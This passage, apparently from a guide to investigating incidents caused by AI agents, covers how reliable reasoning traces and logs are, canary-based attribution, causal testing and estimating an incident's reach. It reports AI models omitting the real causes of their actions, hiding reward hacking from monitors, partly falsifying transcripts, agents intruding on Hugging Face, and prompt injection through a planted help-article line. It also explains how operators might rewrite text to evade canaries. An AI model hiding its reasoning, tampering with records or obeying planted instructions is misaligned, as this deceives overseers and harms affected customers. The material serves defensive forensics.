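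Completeness is much less certain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A responder who asks the support agent why it sent an email may likewise get a standard explanation that leaves out part of what happened.

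### Hints that models use but do not mention

The best-known test of whether reasoning traces are complete is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the model changed its answer to match, checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. According to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently used the hint without mentioning it.

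*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the test with the same six types of hint. One cites a Stanford professor's opinion, another puts the supposed answer in the question's metadata, and a third gives an answer said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. Every hint points to a wrong answer, so a model that chooses that answer was probably influenced by the hint.

A trace can mention a hint without relying on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore uses a judge model to label whether each trace never mentions the hint, mentions it without depending on it, or uses it as a reason. Responders could sort the support agent's traces the same way, by whether they omit the planted line, only mention it, or cite it as a reason to act.

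Hint tests may understate how useful traces are in agent incidents. A model can adopt a suggested answer in one step, but breaking into a server takes planning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. That would make a trace more informative about a long intrusion than about the shop's single email.

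### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Training can also make traces less complete. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the company's overview, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details.

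According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Someone reading only the traces would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

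Figures like these affect how much responders can infer when a trace does not mention something. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the planted line caused a particular leak, and the trace never mentions the line. Assume traces never mention a line that had no effect. If the model omits the real cause 11.2% of the time, the probability that the line was responsible falls to about 10%. If it omits the cause 36.4% of the time, the probability falls only to about 27%. These probabilities are illustrative, because Google measured reward hacking in a small run that was not part of any production model.

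A reasoning trace that cites an instruction as a reason for an action is better evidence of the instruction's influence than a trace that doesn't mention it. If the agent writes that it will send the records because of an instruction in the article, responders know that the model had read the instruction and gave it as a reason. They would still need repeated runs to estimate how much the instruction changed the agent's behaviour.

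### Whether models can hide their reasoning

Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that traces stay useful, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Even without such training, a model might deliberately leave incriminating reasoning out of its trace. A study by OpenAI and three universities tested whether models could control their traces on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most models below 10%. In one case, GPT-5.2 identified a forbidden word in its reasoning and then used it four more times.

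This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it does not rule out omissions, which don't require a model to control its reasoning. The result also varies by model. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released before the test existed, controls its reasoning better than any current model.

Newer models make it harder to judge how far reasoning traces can be trusted. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "confused reporting" about this could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor (TNW, 2026). According to thezvi's summary, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, but it gets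 worse at hard tasks when it does.

Responders should therefore look up the published monitoring results for the exact model in their incident. A trace deserves more weight if the model did well in those tests, but even then it is not proof.

### Why the receiving system's log comes first

Agents may also tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood found that agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. To establish what an agent did, responders should start with the log of the system it acted on.

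| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving system's log, such as the mail server's | That an email went out, when and to whom | Gives no reason for the action; an intruder with administrator access may have changed it |
| Harness's record of tool calls | What the agent requested and what came back | May omit or misstate calls |
| Reasoning trace | What reasons the model wrote down before acting | May omit the real cause |
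| Agent's answer to a later question | Little by itself, though it may suggest where to look | May describe a method the model did not use |

If the trace shows that the agent decided not to send the records, but the mail server's log shows that it sent them, the shop has had a leak. The receiving system's log is better evidence than the trace only if the agent could not write to that log. The shop's agent can send mail but has no administrator rights on the mail server, so the log is reliable on this point.

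Reasoning traces are still the best available evidence of motive. They corrected the early belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) also lists better "model forensics" among the expected benefits of readable reasoning.

### Why investigators use models to read logs

Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI eventually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

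The shop's investigation is smaller, but after four months it would still have to cover around 240,000 tickets. A simple program can list every email that went to an address other than the customer's. Working out which articles the agent had read and whether its replies make sense requires reading the text, and few companies have enough staff to do that by hand.

### Correct answers without evidence

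A model that reads logs can give the right answer even when the records do not support it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it was relying on by label, such as "in-3".

In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. It cited "in-3" as its basis. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each had to answer three questions about the records:

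- Did the account number appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier records contained the number?
- Which of those records had the agent cited?

To answer the last question, the reader needs a table that connects the agent's labels to the stored records. If H is the set of earlier records that contain the number, B is the set of labels the agent cited and m is the table, the answer is

J = H ∩ m(B)

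which means the records that both contain the number and appear among the agent's citations. Without m, a reader can see that the bill contains the number and guess that "in-3" means the bill. The guess may be right, but the evidence does not establish it, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Yun and colleagues used 64 cases, of which 28 could not be resolved without the table.

| Reader and records | Supported answer | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported answer | Unsupported but right |
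|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna, no table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In all 64 cases without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value, so its errors did not come from poor searching. It made them by filling the gap in the evidence with the most likely answer. An ordinary accuracy test would have marked 22 of its 26 unsupported answers correct.

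The table helped the models a great deal but did not make them reliable. With the complete table, each model still got 15 of the citation questions wrong across all 64 cases. A simple matching program, given the same records, got all 64 right with or without the table.

The experiment covers one simulated bank and 13 tasks, and both models ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger settings might do better. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose and did not measure how often real systems lose it. Their advice to preserve such links is still sound, because no model can recover a link that nobody recorded. If the shop's harness logs that the agent used "document 2" but not which version of which article, a model will probably name the refund article, but the shop could not defend that finding if the article's author disputed it.

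### SecRespond and the traces that raise no alert

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on a larger part of the responder's job. They attacked ten of their own cloud servers over real network connections, then saved a copy of each disk. An AI agent received the disk copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to report how the intruder got in, what they left behind and how to clean up.

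Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert. The rest left changes to files and settings that the agent had to find itself. Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints. Three models from different developers graded each report on detection (whether it found and explained the problem) and planning (whether it proposed a complete fix). Their scores closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints.

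Wang and colleagues tested 23 models, and none found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

The models tended to follow the alerts and go no further. On average they scored 75.4% for detecting things like malicious files and processes, but 58.8% for detecting the footholds that let an intruder return. Their plans often began with a correct step, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the server still worked.

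The models still did far better than the existing automated scanner, which scored 2.1% on footholds. They also improved when Wang and colleagues gave them a written procedure based on the routines of human responders. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of footholds rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another server, probably because it stopped looking once it had covered the categories in the procedure, a mistake people also make when they follow a checklist too literally.

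SecRespond covers conventional intrusions, so it measures how well models investigate incidents but not how well they understand another agent's behaviour. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which may score higher.

### METR's problems with its AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues report problems with using models to investigate other models. Their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

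A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

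GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They think a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but no team could have read that much material in the time available.

Some of their checks did not depend on trusting the analysts. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. They also compared their reconstructed times with exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls. Both checks take little effort, and a smaller organisation could copy them.

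### When commercial models refuse forensic work

Responders may be unable to get help from a model. Commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests because the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

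Filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues at first, even though they were working inside OpenAI with its own model. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 refused on every attempt to investigate a server infected by a self-spreading software package, so its score covers only nine servers. Using an open-weight model instead does not seem to reduce quality much. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model Hugging Face used, came within three percentage points of Opus 4.7 on detection and within seven on planning.

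Providers have since made some exceptions for defenders. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters, and they call this access crucial to their work. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders in its Fairwind Programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google did this because it feared misuse of the model's hacking abilities, so the programme was not designed specifically for incident response. Both exceptions require the provider to approve the user first, so they are little help to a company that discovers a breach before it has been approved. An organisation that expects to need such access should apply in advance and keep a local model ready.

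### A procedure for using model findings

The shop can use models to search its records without treating their reports as evidence. For the leaked customer records, the work could go as follows:

1. Give every log entry, document and tool result a permanent number before a model reads any of them. Keep the table that connects the agent's own labels to these numbers.
2. Let the analyst model read a copy of the records, and give it no means of sending data out. The records include the planted instruction, which the analyst may also follow.
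3. Require a record number for every finding, and tell the model to answer "not established" when a link is missing.
4. Use ordinary software for any check that needs no judgement, such as whether quoted text appears in the cited record or whether an email's recipient matches the mail server's log.
5. Have a person open the original records behind each key fact. A fact is key if it would change whom the shop notifies, what it shuts down or whom it holds responsible.
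6. Have the same person check a random sample of the remaining findings. If 59 findings contain no errors, the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.
7. Put the same questions to a model from a different family, without showing it the first model's answers, and have a person settle any disagreements.

The second model should also come from a different family than the agent under investigation, to avoid the position Wijk and colleagues were in with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason to mix families is that one model may find what another misses. In SecRespond, Qwen3.7 Max was best at detecting footholds, while GLM-5.1 had the highest detection score for overall investigation quality.

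Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. In Yun and colleagues' test, Luna and Sonnet, which come from different companies, made the same unsupported guess in 11 of the 64 cases without the table, and it happened to be right. They never did this when they had the table. If two models agree that the agent acted on the refund article, a person at the shop still has to find the log entry that links the article to the email.

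## Finding out who ran the agent and what caused the action

Once the shop has a log entry linking the refund article to the leaked records, its manager will probably ask who is to blame. Security teams call this kind of work attribution, and with a human intruder it mostly means naming the person or group behind an attack. With an agent, people use the word for three separate problems:

- who ran the agent, meaning the person or organisation whose account it worked from
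- which input made it act, such as a line in a help article
- which part went wrong, when several agents or components handled the task in turn

Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. The shop always knew it ran the support agent, but this doesn't explain the email. Hugging Face knew a great deal about what its intruders had done before it learned whose agents they were. It learned that by comparing credentials and other ordinary traces with OpenAI.

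### Why logs can name the wrong actor

Agents often connect to other systems in ways that hide their identity. Several programs may share a service account, using the same login. If the shop's support agent, newsletter software and stock-checking agent all send mail as "shop-mailer", the mail server's log shows one sender for all three. An agent may also use a borrowed token, which lets it act with a staff member's authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that services often log an agent's calls exactly as if the user had made them. If a supervisor lent an agent access to a mailbox and the agent sent the customer records, the log could show the supervisor as the sender.

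Responders can't identify an agent by its behaviour instead. *AI Identity* (2026) rules this out because the same agent can respond differently to the same prompt.

The usual proposal is to give each agent its own identity and record who delegated what to it. A token can name both the user who authorised an action and the agent that performed it. In JSON Web Tokens, a common format, the "act" (actor) field can hold the agent's name. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes further fields for the purpose of the delegation, any limits on it and the full chain of delegation. It requires a token to name only the most recent delegator, so if a clerk delegates to one agent, which delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, the third agent's token must name the second agent but need not name the clerk.

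Each agent also needs to record the requests it receives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Its sample record includes the number of the parent task, so an investigator can follow a chain of tasks back to its start.

According to *AIP* (2026), when one agent delegates to another over common protocols such as MCP or A2A (Agent-to-Agent), nothing yet verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second's or records the handover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that would help, because each handover can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them.

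In the shop's leak, the right agent used a valid key, but a stranger's text had redirected the agent, so better identity records would not have explained the leak. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, and *AI Identity* notes that checking tokens does not prevent it.

### Tracing a stranger's agent with planted text

Identity records mainly help the organisation that issued the accounts. An outsider, such as the Philadelphia police, may have only a form submission. The agent's provider probably has a log of the session, but it has no easy way to find that session among all the others.

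Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose connecting the two sides with canaries. These are pieces of traceable content, unlike the decoy files and accounts that share the name. Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending the shop false refund claims. The protocol would work like this:

1. The shop reports the agent to an authority that providers have agreed to work with, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.
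2. The authority puts a canary into something the agent will read. The shop's next reply might quote a unique reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
3. The agent's harness passes the reply to the model. The code is now in the provider's log, next to the customer's account.
4. The authority notes when the agent read the reply and asks each participating provider to search a short period around that time.
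5. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or give the authority a ranked list of candidates. The authority doesn't see other customers' sessions.

If the agent does not accept messages, the authority has to predict which page or server it will visit next and put the canary there. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

A unique code is enough when the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, searches found every code that Chocron and colleagues put into a conversation or a test server's responses. Software that summarises or cleans up text can remove a code before it reaches the model, so the authority should put it in visible content that the agent needs, such as a filename.

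A dishonest operator can rewrite everything before the model sees it. "Semantic" canaries are meant for this case. They are features of the content's meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. Because each feature is common, the authority secretly picks several from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain at least a set number of them. The table gives results for five canaries with no evasion, after general rephrasing, and after an operator who knew the whole list rewrote every listed feature it found.

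| Agent's activity | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Attacking test websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The web and hacking figures may be too high because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector had more data to analyze.

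The defence against evasion relies on keeping the choice of features secret. To avoid a match in conversation, the operator has to remove at least three of the five chosen features without knowing which they are. The five come from a list of 30, so removing 15 at random would work only half the time, and the operator would have to remove 28 to be certain. These figures hold only if removal and detection are both perfect. In practice, targeted rewriting defeated most conversational canaries.

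Rewriting also damages what the agent reads. In a separate test with nine canaries, it roughly doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, yet the search still found 84.7% of marked conversations. In a test with six canaries, it cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard every session that might be marked, but with nine canaries and six required matches, they would lose 84% of ordinary conversations. A scammer who can tolerate garbled messages might accept some of these losses.

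False matches are a bigger obstacle at a large provider. If 100,000 conversations were active in the search period, a 1.5% false-match rate would flag 1,500 innocent ones. Using nine canaries and requiring six matches lowers the rate to 0.2%, or 200 conversations, but finds only 79% of the marked ones. The authority could also repeat the original test with a new secret choice. If errors in the two rounds were independent, only about 22 innocent conversations would match both times, though some probably match repeatedly because of how their users write.

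The protocol cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no provider has a log. A zero-retention contract could also leave a provider without a log. If the agent has already stopped, it is too late to plant text for it to read, but a provider could still search its logs for distinctive text that the agent is known to have read. The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and 15 hacking challenges, so they do not show how well the search would work on a commercial provider's real logs.

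Even a correct match identifies only an account, whose owner may not be the attacker. Investigators face the same limit when they trace a network address to an internet subscriber. Chocron and colleagues accept that human attackers are just as hard to trace and that existing methods can solve individual cases. They expect agents to cause more incidents than investigators can handle by hand, which is a reason to speed up the current process rather than replace it.

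### Testing a cause by removing it

To find out what made its own agent act, the shop can rerun the agent on the recorded context with and without the suspect passage and compare how often it tries to leak records.

Suppose the agent attempts the leak in 30 of 100 runs with the planted line and in 1 of 100 without it. A rate far above the agent's 1% average is plausible, because this context has already produced a leak. With leak rates p₁ = 0.30 and p₀ = 0.01, the difference is

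p₁ − p₀ = 0.29

and, with n₁ = n₀ = 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀] = 1.96 × √[0.0021 + 0.000099] ≈ 0.09

The line therefore raises the leak rate in this context by roughly 20 to 38 percentage points. The formula is approximate when a count is as low as one, but a method better suited to small counts gives 20 to 39.

Assuming that the line never prevents a leak, about 29 of every 30 leaks with the line present would not have happened without it. It is therefore about 97% likely that the original email depended on the line, although this estimate is rough because the second set of runs produced only one leak.

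*ContextCite* (2024), which describes a method for tracing a model's output to its sources, notes that deleting a sentence may affect others that depend on it. The shop should therefore also try replacing the line with a harmless one of similar length. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes this control and several others, including keeping the words but changing their apparent source. For example, if the agent obeys the line in an article but ignores it in a customer's ticket, the agent trusts its own articles too much.

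Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should claim part of an agent's history caused its behaviour without running a test like this. Reading finished records can mislead. In one set of simulated attacks, data returned by online services carried the harmful text in 84.9% of successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the tasks the researchers could classify. The first figure alone would make such data look especially dangerous.

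Re-running can also mislead, especially when the tools run again too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but at the two failure rates tested they differed from the original run in 9 and 20 of the 24 cases. This happened because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator, and saving that position removed every difference. Responders should therefore compare an unedited re-run with the original incident before they start removing anything.

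An agent could apply a similar test before it acts. *AgentSentry* (2026) freezes the agent's state when new outside content arrives and re-runs the next step under controlled conditions to see whether the user's request or the new content is causing the action. Scanning the text alone is not enough, because the same action can be legitimate in one case and the result of an attack in another.

### How accurately published methods find the source

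The basic removal method is called leave-one-out. Instead of counting actions, it measures how much the probability of the recorded response falls when one passage is missing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for passage i as

sᵢ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without cᵢ)

where Y is the response, C is everything the model read and cᵢ is the passage. A high score means the response becomes much less likely without it. ContextCite removes many different combinations of passages and fits a simple model to estimate how much each one matters. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which reflect how strongly it connects different parts of the text. These methods are difficult to use with a hosted model if the provider doesn't reveal its probabilities or attention weights.

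Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, tested several methods on 1,041 questions about agents' actions. They point out that one action can have several sources. For instance, when an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision may come from company policy and the booking number from the customer. At the shop, the planted line supplied the outside address and the database supplied the records.

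| Method | Correct source ranked first |
|---|---:|
| Leave-one-out, on three small stand-in models | 32.5–45.2% |
| ContextCite, on the same models | 36.9–42.4% |
| GPT-4.1 reading the record | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the record | 60.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' system, combining three small models | 64.5% |

Even the best system was wrong about a third of the time. The two removal methods did worst, but they measured how passages affected stand-in models rather than the model that had acted. If the provider still offers the original model, the shop can test it directly, and removal would probably work better than these results suggest. The other methods are still useful for choosing which passages to test.

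### Causes that act together

Removing one passage at a time can give the wrong answer when two passages matter. Suppose the shop finds the planted line in the refund article and a suspicious note in the agent's memory. The table shows hypothetical leak rates for two possibilities.

| Passages present | Leak rate if both are needed | Leak rate if either is enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| Article line and memory note | 30% | 30% |
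| Article line only | 1% | 30% |
| Memory note only | 1% | 30% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

If both are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 29 points, so each looks fully responsible and the two effects add up to twice the true total. If either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so the shop would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this case overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) illustrates it with two people who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same time. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but not if neither had.

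The Shapley value is one way to divide the credit among causes. It averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies it to the steps of an agent's run. In an artificial example where two steps had to fail together, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

Two incidents can have the same Shapley values but need different fixes. Each passage gets 14.5 points in both columns of the table, but the shop can stop the leaks by removing one passage in the first case and has to remove both in the second. With two suspects, it should test all four combinations. With ten, there are 1,024 combinations, which would take more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs per combination. The shop could use fewer runs by removing each suspect separately, then removing all of them and putting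 each back on its own. This would distinguish the two cases in the table, though it could miss more complicated combinations.

### Which agent or step went wrong

Suppose the shop divides the work among an agent that reads articles, one that looks up customers and one that sends email. The email agent sent the records, but it may only have carried out a bad instruction from the article-reading agent. Researchers call the search for the original mistake "failure attribution".

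*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling the runs and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. The best accuracy from automated methods was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

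Results in 2026 are much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces the failure back through the map. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the failure to the second agent. On Who&When, it found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%. Most of the improvement on steps comes from the method rather than the newer model, which found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it simply read the whole record.

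Scores above 90% need more caution. They come from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank steps by their wording. It found the right step in 90.9% of Who&When Pro runs but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant. On agent frameworks that were not in its training data, it did no better overall than always blaming the last step.

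*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains part of the gap. In one group of Who&When Pro runs, the agent's written reasoning stops just after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, without understanding the mistake, but a real incident would not contain this clue. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

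| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Who&When, natural | Best of Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, natural | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, natural | Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, natural | Duan and colleagues | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, inserted | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.9% |

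Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, also measured how much complete records help. Their system found the right step in about 17% of runs when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30.3% when also given the inputs and settings. Letting it re-run parts of the task raised this to 33.3%. For the shop, keeping full records seems to matter more than being able to re-run everything.

These tools are better for narrowing the search than for giving a final answer. DeFA was within three steps of the labelled mistake in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, so a person could read the surrounding steps and then test them. Shah's method can help with the testing by repeating the run many times from each step to find the last point where a fresh decision could still have changed the outcome. In Shah's example, a support agent obeys a planted instruction to issue a refund, and that point is the step where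 the agent decides to pay, not the later step that sends the money. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples.

Which agent is at fault also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent, rather than the one that made the earliest mistake, if the later agent was supposed to check for errors and missed one. At the shop, Zhang and colleagues' rule would probably assign the fault to the reader that passed on the planted instruction, while Chen and colleagues' rule would assign it to the email agent if that agent was supposed to check recipients. The records are the same under either rule, so more evidence would not settle the disagreement.

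### Technical causes and responsible parties

Each kind of finding justifies different actions.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The account behind a session | Asking the provider to stop the agent, or seeking the owner's details through legal process | Whether the owner, a thief with the key or someone else's planted text directed the agent |
| An input that makes the action more likely | Removing it and checking other runs that read it | Who wrote it, and whether the deployer should have guarded against it |
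| The step or component that failed | Repairing it or adding a check | Who had a duty to prevent the failure |

None of these findings settles legal responsibility. Liu and colleagues warn that the chains of evidence their system recovers do not assign responsibility to individuals and should support human judgement in serious cases, not replace it. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, a planted instruction turns a browsing agent against a third party. They treat the operator's account as responsible for the session, although an outside attacker is the immediate cause of the harm. A court could divide responsibility differently after considering contracts, warnings and what each party could reasonably have prevented.

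An incident report should name each party that contributed to the action and give the evidence for what it did. Writing only that the model did it may describe the events accurately, but it doesn't identify who was responsible. In the Philadelphia case, the model wrote the false tip, but Anthropic set the model's limits and gave it access to live websites. In the shop case, someone planted the line, the shop let its agent email any address, and the provider supplied a model that sometimes follows instructions in strangers' text.

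## How far the incident reached and who must be told

The shop now has good evidence that the planted line caused the leaked email. It still has to find out what else the agent did while the line was in the article. Responders can take what the records prove the agent did as a lower bound, and everything it could have reached in that time, through its own permissions and those of any other agent it could instruct, as an upper bound.

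Responders already work this way with human intruders. For the accounts clerk's mailbox, the audit log lists the documents the stranger opened, and the clerk's permissions determine which ones the stranger could have opened. With agents, the upper bound is harder to work out because text can carry an incident from one system to another.

### Mapping what the agent could reach

One way to compute the upper bound is to draw a graph. Its nodes are identities (agents and accounts), tokens and keys, tools, and data stores. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can use, read, change or instruct B. Responders start with the compromised agent, s, and repeatedly add whatever the arrows lead to:

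R₀ = {s}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : an arrow leads to v from some node in Rₖ}

They stop when a round adds nothing new, and the final set is the upper bound.

Suppose the shop runs two more agents. A refunds agent reads the same memory store as the support agent and holds a key to the payment system. A reporting agent reads the support agent's ticket summaries and can edit the staff's shared files. The shop has 90,000 customers.

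| Round | What responders add | Why it is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email key and database key | The support agent holds them |
| 1 | Shared memory and ticket summaries | The support agent writes to them |
| 2 | Any outside email address; records of all 90,000 customers | The two keys give access |
| 2 | Refunds agent and reporting agent | They read the memory and the summaries |
| 3 | Payment key and staff files | The two other agents can use them |
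| 4 | Payment system | The payment key gives access |

The support agent's own keys reach only email and the customer database, but the incident could also reach the payment system. The support agent could save a false note, such as "this customer is owed £500", and the refunds agent could act on it. Responders would miss this if they checked only the support agent's keys. Direct delegation has the same effect, as does any output that another agent later reads as input.

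An arrow that depends on an agent obeying a piece of text is less certain than one that depends on a key. Responders should mark the difference but keep the arrow even if the agent rarely obeys. If the refunds agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of following a false note each time it reads it, and it reads the note 1,000 times, the chance that it follows the note at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

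The graph has to show permissions as they were during the incident, which may differ from today's, and include connections that nobody planned. At OpenAI, for example, agents instructed one another through notes on a package server. A graph of approved permissions would have left out that route, so it would not have given an upper bound on how far the incident could have reached.

Responders can then narrow the range from both ends. Each harmful action they find raises the lower bound. If the payment system's own log is complete and shows no unusual refunds, they can remove that system from the upper bound, but only for the period the log covers.

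### Estimating leaks in a week without logs

Suppose the planted line was live for 21 days, and the agent handled 42,000 tickets in that time. The shop's logs go back only 14 days and cover 28,000 of them. A search of those logs finds 40 emails with customer records that went to the outside address. That is one leak in 700 tickets, a lower rate than the one in 100 assumed so far.

If the rate was the same in the missing week, its 14,000 tickets produced about

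40 × 14,000 / 28,000 = 20

more leaks, for a total of about 60. Chance alone makes this uncertain. If leaks happen independently of one another, a rough 95% range for the missing week is

20 ± 1.96 × √(20 + 10) ≈ 20 ± 11

or between 9 and 31 leaks. The 20 under the root allows for luck in the missing week itself. The 10 allows for error in a rate that rests on only 40 cases.

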